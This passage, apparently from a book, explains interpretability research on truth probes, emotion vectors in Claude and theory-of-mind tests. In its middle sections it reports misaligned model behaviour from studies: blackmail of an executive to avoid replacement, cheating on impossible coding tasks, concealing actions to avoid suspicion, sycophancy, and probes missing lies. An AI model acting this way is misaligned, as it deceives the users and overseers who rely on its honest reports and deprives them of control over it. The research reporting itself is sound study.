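Researchers also disagree about whether a model has a single truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of truth on Llama 3.3:

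| Kind | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and transferred well to the other four kinds. The fictional and ethical statements make it hard to say that the probes detect whether a statement matches the world, because Frodo never existed and "true" for the ethical statements means behaviour that people generally consider right.

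The probes failed on two kinds of lying. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and named an answer. They collected cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that only false statements followed the instruction. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on both. A probe trained on the dishonest-person statements scored 0.28 on ordinary ones, meaning it usually ranked the false statement above the true one. It had probably learned to detect whether a statement followed the instruction instead of whether it was true.

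A probe trained on all the data at once did well on every kind of truth. Ying and colleagues found directions that worked across all the data, removed them from the activity and trained new probes on what was left. Some of the new directions worked on one kind of truth but did little better than guessing on the rest. The researchers conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction might just be a sum of several specific ones. This would explain their results from steering a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specific directions helped, and on average they raised the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. The general direction is useful for detecting falsehoods, but on this evidence the model doesn't rely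 on it to answer factual questions. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, it does well on uniformity but badly on use.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, also changed the directions. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting when the model gave in to the user, in both a large and a small Llama model, but after post-training they scored 0.62 and 0.59. The model still represented giving in, but less similarly to how it represented ordinary falsehood. A probe for factual truth could therefore easily miss an assistant asserting something it represents as false.

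### Statements that take more working out

Nearly all these statements require recalling only a fact or two. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) gradually made the statements harder. The easiest were about one city. Others joined two facts with "and" or required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The paper also used arithmetic problems with one, two or three operations.

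In an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, a probe could separate true counting statements from false ones almost perfectly when they listed two cities, but its performance dropped when they listed three. With two cities, the model can check that both are in the named country, so three may be the first case that requires real counting. On lists of five, a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82 by the measure that Ying and colleagues used, while one trained on lists of two scored only 0.57. The model's activity therefore contained information about the truth of the longer statements, but in a different direction from the one that worked for the shorter ones. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

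Poulis and colleagues found that the direction also depended on the layer. In some early layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards, putting false statements above true ones. This would happen if the probe had learned which names go together. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked both plain and negated statements well.

The truth direction also changed when Poulis and colleagues added instructions, putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the original. The question alone had little effect, so the change may come from the model preparing to reply. The instructions also made some probes more general. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to facts about cities without instructions, but scored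 0.96 with them.

These models had between two and nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, and the harder statements were also longer. A probe may fail at the full stop only because the model hasn't finished the calculation. People also need time to work out whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. Many newer models write out their intermediate steps before they answer, and the study didn't test any of those.

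### What a person can do with a claim

Suppose a city hides its lead test results for two years, and everything published in that time says the tap water is safe. A language model trained on those texts would probably represent "the water is safe" as true, and a reader who trusts the local paper would believe it. Both would have a state that came from what they had read, affected what they said next, and was false.

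But Ines can also buy a kit and test her own tap. The result depends on the lead in the water, whatever anyone has written about it. A model that only reads and predicts text can compare one text with another, but it cannot test the water.

Search tools help with part of this problem by letting a model compare sources and find news from after its training, so it can correct outdated facts. But during those two years, a search would have returned the city's assurances. Search helps only if somebody has checked the water and published the result. If a model instead runs a program to calculate (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), or reads a sensor in the water main, the answer doesn't depend on what people believe.

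A tool may also change what a model answers without changing what it represents as true. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the prompt instead of in the training documents, the model used it but often abandoned it when challenged, and its internal activity still distinguished the claim from real knowledge. Search results also reach the model as text in its prompt, so a correct result that contradicts the training data might have an equally shallow effect, though the experiment tested only falsehoods.

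Ines is also accountable for what she says. If she tells a neighbour that the water is safe and the neighbour's child falls ill, the neighbour can ask how she knew, blame her and stop trusting her. That gives her a reason to check before she speaks and to correct herself afterwards. A truth direction only sorts statements, which doesn't amount to accepting responsibility for them. Developers can train a model to cite its evidence and withdraw its mistakes, and the company that runs it may have to answer for the harm. But a model that hasn't been given a memory starts each conversation with no record of what it told users in earlier ones.

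## Love and anger inside a language model

Researchers can look for emotions in a language model much as Marks and Tegmark looked for truth, by comparing its internal activity on different kinds of text. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that did this for 171 emotion words. The researchers found a direction in the model's activity for each word and called it an emotion vector. Two of the words were "loving" and "angry", which nearly match the two reactions that Facebook once gave equal points.

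### Making an emotion vector

Claude first wrote short stories on 100 topics, such as a neighbour's tree falling on someone's property. It wrote 12 per topic for each emotion, 205,200 in all, and was told never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. In one "angry" story, the narrator has asked a neighbour three times to trim a pine tree, which now lies across the narrator's roof. The narrator slams down a coffee mug so hard that it shatters, then looks for a lawyer's number.

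The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They averaged the activity from the 50th token of each story onward, since the emotion might not show before then. Then they calculated:

emotion vector = average for that emotion's stories − average for all 171 emotions

The stories for every emotion covered the same topics, so the subtraction cancels much of what comes from topics such as trees, weddings or lost wallets. To find other patterns unrelated to emotion, the researchers had Claude write emotionless dialogues. They identified the directions along which activity varied most across these dialogues and removed enough of them from every vector to account for half the variation in the dialogues.

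In an invented example with two numbers, suppose the activity averages (3, 2) for the angry stories and (1, 1) for all the stories, so the difference is (2, 1). If the neutral dialogues differ from one another only in the second number, which might reflect sentence length, removing that direction leaves (2, 0). As with the truth direction, the dot product of this vector with the activity at each token of a new text measures how active "angry" is there.

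### Emotions that nobody names

To test the vectors on something other than Claude's stories, the researchers wrote twelve messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. They measured activity at the last token before Claude's reply. A message about a coworker who was promoted by taking credit for the user's project activated "angry", and one from someone still grateful for their partner after 30 years of marriage activated "loving". All twelve messages activated "loving" to some extent, which the researchers connect with Claude's tendency to reply with sympathy.

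Another test changed only the dose in a user's message. The user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which could kill. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two messages, but in the late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The vector seems to reflect the danger, or the worried reply it warrants. Frightening words can't explain the difference, because the messages differ by only one digit, and neither can the user's mood, since the user feels great in both.

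The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect what Claude says it prefers. They asked it to pick one activity from every possible pair in a list of 64, then converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated "blissful" tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74).

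The researchers then steered the model with one vector at a time, applying it at the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously level with a rival would win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

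This is good evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices, but the steering was strong enough to also distort how the model interpreted the options. When the researchers steered Claude with the "blissful" vector at the same strength and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote cheerfully about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the change in the scores may have come from Claude misreading an activity rather than liking it more. At a lower strength, Claude still mentioned the fraud but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity".

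### What "loving" and "angry" change

One user told Claude that a dead grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The "loving" representation was very active while Claude wrote that the user was finding comfort in a meaningful pattern, and less active while Claude gently explained that brains are good at finding patterns. In other conversations, it was also most active in the sycophantic parts of a reply.

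Steering showed that the "loving" vector contributes to this behaviour. Another user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test with a sealed, dated painting. With "loving" added, it called the paintings a "profound gift" and advised the user to paint with intention. With "loving" subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly than usual. Across the test, adding "loving", "happy" or "calm" made replies more sycophantic, and subtracting them made replies harsher.

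"Angry" was active when a user asked for game features to keep young, lower-income people spending on games of chance. It was most active while Claude listed the harms and had mostly faded by the time Claude offered other help. In transcripts from Claude's training, "angry" was also active when Claude refused to help design features that would get children addicted.

The researchers steered with "angry" in a test where an earlier version of the model, playing a company's email assistant, learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. A little added anger made Claude more likely to blackmail him, but a lot made it less likely. At the highest setting, Claude told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten him with. The researchers concluded from the transcripts that extreme anger had disrupted its planning, as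 it often does in people.

### Whose emotion is it?

A model that reads an angry complaint and writes a calm answer has to distinguish the anger in the complaint from the calm in its answer. To study this, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They then built separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's.

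For a given emotion, the speaker and listener vectors were nearly at right angles, so the model does distinguish an angry speaker from an angry listener. But the vector for an angry speaker was much the same whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and also when the researchers renamed them "Person 1" and "Person 2". They found no set of emotion vectors specific to the model itself.

The vectors for the other party's emotions also contain some information about how to respond. When the researchers wrote "Hi, Claude" and steered with the vector for an angry listener, Claude apologised. The speaker vectors most similar to that one were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile".

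### No lasting mood

A person may stay angry through breakfast and an unrelated phone call. The vectors that represent emotions in Claude don't persist like this. In one test, a text described a calm person and an upset person, then mentioned them again later. When the text returned to each person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again, while the other stayed low. The model can do this because of attention, a mechanism that lets it retrieve information from its activity at earlier tokens when that information is relevant, so it doesn't have to keep the emotion active throughout.

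The researchers searched for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier to identify a character's emotion from the model's activity. They used dialogues in which the character had a described emotion but hid it or talked about something unrelated. The classifier picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76 per cent of cases when the character hid it and 39 per cent when the character discussed a neutral topic, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, even the passages that activated it most did so very weakly and had little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues, but they acknowledge that a lasting state could exist in a form their methods can't detect.

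They also found vectors for emotions that a situation suggests but the speaker doesn't express. The one for anger was active when users complained about Claude and it answered calmly, while the ordinary "angry" vector was not. When the researchers steered the model with the matching vector for fear, a character whose creditor had threatened to kill him insisted that he wasn't afraid of anything. They therefore think these vectors represent holding an emotion back, not the emotion itself.

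### A replication in another model

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the first part of the study on Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, in a version not trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories from the same instructions, and Gemma read them.

Both studies looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. In Claude, the main direction ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In Gemma, the correlation was 0.72. The next direction ran from low to high intensity and had correlations of 0.66 and 0.67 with people's ratings in the two models. But in Gemma, this match depended on using all 171 emotions and on reading the later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

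Much of this structure was present before Gemma did any processing. Hollowell also built vectors from only the embeddings of the words in the stories. The main direction of these vectors had a correlation of 0.48 with ratings of pleasantness, but the second had a correlation of only 0.18 with ratings of intensity. Finding similar emotions close together is therefore weak evidence of anything like an emotion, because the words in each story would produce much of that pattern on their own.

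Hollowell then checked which single token activated each vector most in 47,274 ordinary documents. For 90 of the 171 vectors, it was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the". In 36 of these, it was a bare numeral, usually the digit in a label like "NAME_1" that had replaced somebody's name in a chat log. Even in strongly activating documents that contained the emotion word, that word activated the vector most in only 9 of 148 cases.

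These results don't mean that the vectors detect numbers, because random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, 66 per cent of the time, and the passages around the vectors' peaks usually contained the right emotion. But the results are a reason not to read much into a single brightly highlighted word in a picture of a model's activity. The replication left out steering, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses its vectors as Claude does.

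### Emotions or situations?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the emotion vectors may mainly represent situations rather than emotions. Stories about desperate people are also about people running out of options, so the "desperate" vector might represent that situation, and "angry" might represent something like "somebody broke a promise and hasn't put it right". The vectors would still be active where we'd expect, because people describe situations in emotional language. Steering would still work too, by pushing the model towards whatever usually happens next in the situation.

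The shared topics in Anthropic's stories are a partial answer. In one "happy" story, for example, an inventor learns that someone else has already patented his device and is relieved, because his wife had been worrying about their savings. The same event can contribute to very different vectors. But Claude added the detail about the savings to make the happiness believable, so each story still has a situation that matches its emotion.

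Peiris draws most of her evidence from the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In one set of tests, steering towards unpleasant emotions such as paranoia made the model stop and think more and take fewer destructive actions. Steering towards perfectionism, a personality trait rather than an emotion, had the same effect, which suggests that both changed how careful the model was. Another episode, in which "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose while the model presented a wrong proof, is less convincing because people are often satisfied with wrong proofs too.

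More seriously, she misreports the original study. She says that steering with the "desperate" vector changed the tone of Claude's output but not its behaviour. Anthropic reported nearly the reverse. On coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Claude cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers subtracted the vector and about 70 per cent when they added it. An example transcript with the vector added showed no visible desperation. The vector clearly affects behaviour, whether it represents an emotion or a situation.

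Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. In one, it widened a margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. In the safety report, analysis with sparse autoencoders showed that features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, but the report gave no results for emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were flat in the same episodes, monitoring them would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

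That result wouldn't settle what "angry" represents. People can conceal things calmly, and Anthropic doesn't claim that emotion vectors drive everything Claude does. For anger, the two explanations also overlap. Many psychologists think emotions arise from appraisals, which are evaluations of a situation, such as how it affects you and who caused it. A state that represents "he wronged me, and he could have done otherwise" describes a situation and is also a large part of being angry.

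### What emotions do to thinking

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) describe two functions of emotion. One is appraisal, which they think Claude shows to some degree. The other is to temporarily reorganise how a person thinks and acts. Fear, for example, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions, and makes the person readier to run. They argue that nothing like this happens in Claude, because every token goes through the same fixed sequence of computations.

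Goldenberg and Gross argue this from the model's design and don't report any measurements. The sequence is fixed, but what the model attends to depends on the text, so anger could in principle make it attend more to the offence. Researchers could test this by steering with "angry" and recording which earlier tokens the model attends to. The Mythos Preview results are some evidence against Goldenberg and Gross on the speed of decisions, since steering changed how long the model deliberated before it acted. But they would also want such changes to last through an episode and affect several processes together, which neither study of Claude has shown.

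Another objection is that brain scans show no consistent pattern for each human emotion. On this view, a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of what fear means than like a state of fear. But averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories vary, so the vector's existence doesn't show that the model represents every case of fear in the same way.

### Anger, part by part

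Anger in a person usually combines several things, and the evidence for each of them in Claude is different.

| Part of anger | In Paul | In Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging that somebody did wrong | He thinks the city lied about the water | "Angry" is active for stolen credit and for plans to exploit gamblers |
| Bodily arousal | His heart races and his face is hot | It has no body, though its vectors distinguish intense emotions from mild ones |
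| Urge to act | He wants to confront the mayor | Adding "angry" makes it threaten or expose someone |
| Lasting through an episode | He is still angry after breakfast | Researchers found no lasting state |
| Experience | Being angry feels like something to him | Nobody has tested this |

The judgement is the closest match, but Paul is angry about a wrong done to him. In the examples where the "angry" vector was active during Claude's own work, the victims were other people, such as gamblers and children. When users insulted Claude's answers, the vector stayed inactive. That might be because criticism isn't necessarily a wrong, or because Claude's training as an assistant discourages angry replies.

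The evidence on the urge to act comes from steering, which shows what added anger does but not how often anger affects Claude's behaviour without steering. Representing intensity is also very different from bodily arousal; a doctor can know that panic raises the pulse without panicking.

### Love and the particular person

Love includes warmth, concern for how the other person's life goes, and attachment to that person in particular. Of these, the "loving" vector captures warmth best. When the researchers grouped the vectors by similarity, "loving" was in a group with "kind", "compassionate" and "grateful", while "infatuated" was in another with "jealous", "lonely" and "heartbroken".

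It is less clear whether the "loving" vector represents concern. Someone who loved the painter would worry about the painter's belief that paintings predict disasters, and might try to talk them out of it. Claude did this without steering, but encouraged the belief when the vector was added. The vector therefore seems closer to a loving manner than to wanting what is good for somebody. But it is still compatible with honest concern. It was very active when a user said they had given up most of their friends for Claude, and Claude replied that it was worried about their isolation.

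Attachment is the hardest part of love to find. In one of the "loving" stories, a father named James travels to all of his daughter Ava's Rubik's cube competitions. If another girl became faster and friendlier than Ava, James wouldn't transfer his love to her, because it grew out of his years with Ava. Other "loving" stories are about a neighbour's dog, a wife and a favourite teacher. Averaging the stories keeps what they have in common and removes Ava, so the method couldn't have found a state of loving one particular individual even if the model had one.

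Claude's behaviour doesn't suggest such a state either. In another set of eight messages, "loving" rose before every reply, including those to someone bored by a sales report and someone who had called Claude's last answer useless. People would sooner call this kindness or good manners than love, since a parent may be kind to every child in a school but love only one of them.

The model can still represent attachment in other people. It can track which character has which emotion, so it could well represent that James loves Ava and use this to predict that he will be at her next competition. For Claude itself to be attached to a user, something about that user would have to last between conversations and affect Claude in a way that no other user could. If a memory file stored each user's name, history and favourite jokes, and an engineer swapped two users' files, Claude would presumably treat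 each user as it had treated the other. James, however, would soon notice if another girl came home in Ava's place, even if she had Ava's diary.

### Whether anything is felt

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and says they don't imply any subjective experience. Probing and steering show what information a network contains and uses. To conclude that the network feels anything, we would also need to know which internal states are felt, and no experiment in the study addresses this.

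The same vectors are also active for the emotions of anyone in the text. If an active "angry" vector were enough for the model to feel anger, it would feel anger whenever it read about a furious character. Someone might accept this, since readers can feel a character's anger, but the feeling would then be part of reading and writing about people in general, not evidence that Claude has a private emotional life.

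Asking the model how it feels doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers asked Claude this while steering it with different vectors. With "happy", it said it was quite content. With "angry", it said it was functioning properly and didn't know whether it had feelings, although steering had raised the probability of the word "angry". Training also changes these reports. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model was asked about Anthropic possibly retiring it and said it had no personal fears about its existence. After the training, it said there was something unsettling about the idea. Training may have changed a feeling or only how the model talks about itself, and the answer would be the same in either case.

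A language model lacks parts of anger and love, but this doesn't prove that it feels nothing. A feeling could be brief, and some people think it could exist without a body, while others think emotions are fundamentally states of the body. Even the evidence Goldenberg and Gross ask for wouldn't show whether a model feels anything, because they are willing to say that a system without conscious feeling has emotions.

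## Whether language models can infer people's motives

To work out why Paul is angry, a language model would have to work out what he believes and wants, the two parts of a reason in Davidson's account. It wouldn't have to feel anger itself. Psychologists call the ability to attribute such states to other people theory of mind. Most tests of it in language models are about beliefs, which are easier to test than desires because the tester can write a story that specifies what a character has and hasn't seen.

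### The false-belief task

Nora finds a closed paper bag labeled "chocolate". The bag is full of popcorn. She has never seen it before, and she doesn't open it. What does she think is inside?

The correct answer is chocolate. Anyone who ignores what Nora believes and reports what is in the bag will say popcorn. But someone could also get the right answer by repeating the label, so a good test needs a second version of the story in which the bag is transparent, so Nora can see the popcorn.

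| Bag | What Nora believes | Answer from reporting the contents | Answer from repeating the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Chocolate | Popcorn (wrong) | Chocolate (right) |
| Transparent | Popcorn | Popcorn (right) | Chocolate (wrong) |

Neither shortcut works for both bags. To get both right, you have to keep what Nora believes separate from what is true, and work out her belief from what she can see.

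The psychologist Michal Kosinski started a dispute by claiming that language models pass theory-of-mind tests. He reported early on that GPT-3.5 scored 93 per cent, about the level of a nine-year-old, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), in which he made small changes to Kosinski's stories, such as making a bag of popcorn transparent. GPT-3.5 often passed the original story but failed to recognise that the character in the new one could see the popcorn, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

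For his published study, Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new tasks, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) compares to the performance of six-year-olds.

### Acting on other people's beliefs

Newer tests require models to act using their understanding of beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models create beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Sally believe that a marble is in the basket when it is in the box, a model could bring her into the room, put the marble in the basket, send her out, and then move the marble to the box. Harder goals combined up to three such beliefs or involved one person's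 belief about another's. For comparison, the researchers turned each task into ordinary questions about a story in which the goal had already been achieved.

The paper's counts for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief give these pass rates:

| Model | Answering questions | Creating the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
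| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

The four models were about equally good at answering questions, but only GPT-5 was as good at acting. The 40 human participants, who had passed two simple screening tasks and did the main tasks by dragging pictures on a screen, scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Their overall pass rate typically varied by about 1 percentage point between settings such as a hotel and a military base, while GPT-5's varied by about 5. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words. *CogToM* (2026), which combines 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task, also found that models did much better on some kinds than on others.

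*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models against opponents that were trying to win. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The person or model always played the employee and earned points by anticipating the employer, a program that was also trying to anticipate the employee. People averaged 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.371 because it shirked almost every time. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average rose to 0.556.

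In the second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, each opponent used one of three levels of reasoning about the other player. GPT-5 did better than people against all three. As the opponent became more sophisticated, GPT-5's results improved, while people's got slightly worse. Another model, DeepSeek, did worse than people overall.

All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better. Neither study tests very directly whether models can infer motives. In a game, each player knows from the rules what the opponent wants, and only the opponent's strategy is hidden. Slater and colleagues say their results don't show how well models would handle desires or intentions.

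### Naming a belief and using it

If a model understands Paul's reasons, it should be able to predict what he will do next. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models that can name a mental state also use it in this way. Each of their 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

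1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

She can't see through the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will therefore pay, and paying is reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers have since added newer models, including GPT-5.

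| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The stories aren't hard for people. Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three human annotators all agreed that the character would be unaware and that the two possible actions fitted. Yet GPT-5 predicted the wrong action in more than a third of the stories, although it almost always correctly identified what the character was unaware of.

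GPT-4o's 15 per cent for judgement is too far below 50 to be the result of guessing. It seems to have been judging people by facts they couldn't have known. Some of these errors may come from the word "reasonable", which could be read as "a good idea, given the mould". But that wouldn't explain the errors about behaviour. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o, told to think step by step, predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. Its reasoning started from the snake and never addressed how the neighbour could know about it.

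When reminded of its own answer to the first question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2 per cent on judgement. In many cases, then, the models could infer what the character knew but failed to use it, much as the taxi network had a good map of Manhattan but still made navigation errors.

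*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found an even wider gap in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored 99.4 per cent on awareness and 28.9 on behaviour. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2, and adding brief training on an answered question from a related story raised it to 69.7. Putting such a question and its answer in the prompt instead raised the behaviour score to 66.0 but lowered the judgement score from 26.2 to 14.0. If the example had taught the model to reason from what people know, both scores should have risen.

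Gu and colleagues had tested the same model on the same stories and found scores of 88.1 for awareness, 38.5 for behaviour and 54.6 for judgement. Saxena and colleagues scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Both studies found a gap between awareness and behaviour, but its size depends on the method. Saxena and colleagues also point out that improvement with help doesn't prove that the model already had the necessary knowledge, since the help supplies some of it.

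### How a model keeps track of a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked inside three models to find out how they answer such questions. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains. By their account, Llama-3-70B finds the answer in four steps:

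1. While processing the story, the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in its group. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of Carla's mark and the cup's mark next to coffee's own mark.
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention finds the place in the story where the same two marks are stored together, and brings back the drink's mark, "second".
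4. Attention then finds the drink marked "second" and brings back the word itself, "coffee".

The researchers call the third and fourth steps lookbacks. The steps work like a library catalogue, where you look up a title to get a shelf number and then use the number to find the book.

To test this account, they used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the model's activity at the last token for that story into the same position for the original story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", because by then the model had already retrieved the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer". Beer is the correct answer to neither story, but it is the first drink in the original, so we'd expect this result if the copied activity meant "the first drink". The result would be hard to explain if the model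 were only associating Carla with coffee.

The right answer to the question of what Bob believes the cup contains is "unknown", because Bob didn't see Carla fill it. Adding the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes the answer to "coffee". The model gives that sentence its own mark and uses it in a third lookback, which retrieves information about Carla when the question is about Bob. The researchers think this information is Carla's mark, but they couldn't confirm it using stories with only two characters.

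Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds but not why it sometimes fails. The stories also specify who can see whom, and the prompt instructs the model to answer "unknown" when a character is unaware. In the Pringles story, by contrast, the model has to infer that nobody can see through the can and then use that fact.

The mechanism is good evidence that a network trained on text can keep separate records for separate people. It records which drink Carla put in which cup, but none of its four steps deals with why she wanted coffee.

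### What users were trying to do

Companies that build assistants have a practical interest in what the person wants, which is the second half of a reason. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024) defines the task as recovering a user's original goal from a record of each screen and each action the user took on it. This record is much richer than a click log, but different motives can still produce the same record, as with the fan and the critic. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) gives the example of someone who books a flight, perhaps for its price or its departure time. It also reports that when people described the intent behind the same session, their descriptions matched in only 80 per cent of web sessions and 76 per cent of phone sessions. A model that agreed with one person's description 80 per cent of the time might therefore be doing as well as anyone could.

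Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, report a higher figure for a related task. They had language models label each action in logs of web searches, programming questions and film ratings with one of six states, such as following a promising lead, getting unhelpful results or giving up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the labels, and GPT-4o challenged them and made the final decision. The labels matched human experts' labels 92.4 per cent of the time on 500 sessions.

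This figure probably overstates how well the models would do on new sessions, because the researchers adjusted the prompts on the same 500 sessions until they reached it. The experts were three doctoral students who read the logs, and nobody asked the users what they had been thinking. Some of the labels also add little to what is in the log. For films, a rating of four or five stars counts as the user finding what they wanted, so a model can get that label right without inferring anything.

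Another test supports this doubt. Adding the labels to the film data improved a measure of predictive accuracy by up to 6.6 per cent over behaviour alone, but by only 1.8 per cent over randomly shuffled labels. On web searches, where clicks were already highly predictive, the labels added almost nothing.

A user's history can help when a single session is ambiguous. Someone who has chosen the cheapest flight on every previous trip probably chose this one for its price too. In *IntPro*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write candidate explanations of what a user is doing and then search the user's history for earlier cases that fit one of them. This improved the model's inferences in three settings.

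### Ines and Paul in the comments

Ines and Paul both click on "New water plant is safe, city says", and this time each leaves a comment. Ines writes, "Good news! Does this cover the old pipes too, or should I keep buying bottled water?" Paul writes, "Safe, says the city. And who paid for the tests?"

A language model could infer a good deal from what Ines and Paul wrote. Ines believes the headline and wants to know whether she can stop buying bottled water. Paul suspects that whoever paid for the tests influenced the results, and he wants other readers to suspect it too. Neither mentions trust or anger, but anyone who knows how people use sarcasm and rhetorical questions can infer them, and a model can learn how people use these from text.

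We can calculate how much a comment like Paul's adds to the click. Suppose that 20 per cent of the people who click on the headline distrust the city. Suppose also that 10 per cent of those readers would write something like Paul's comment, compared with 1 per cent of the others. Then:

probability that the writer distrusts the city = (0.2 × 0.10) ÷ (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.71

The best estimate for both readers from the click alone is 20 per cent. A language model would also give Ines and Paul the same estimate as each other, but its estimate might be better than one from matrix factorisation, because it can use the words of the headline and what people have written about distrusting city governments. It can also learn from text how people usually act on their desires, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that inferring desires from behaviour requires an assumption of this kind.

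Paul's motive is harder to infer than his belief. A father worried about his children could have written the same comment, and so could a candidate for mayor or somebody who sells bottled water. The seller might not believe what the comment implies. A human reader would have the same difficulty as a language model, and both would do better with more of Paul's writing. If he had asked the week before how to get a child's blood tested for lead, it would be much more likely that he wrote the comment out of worry for his children.

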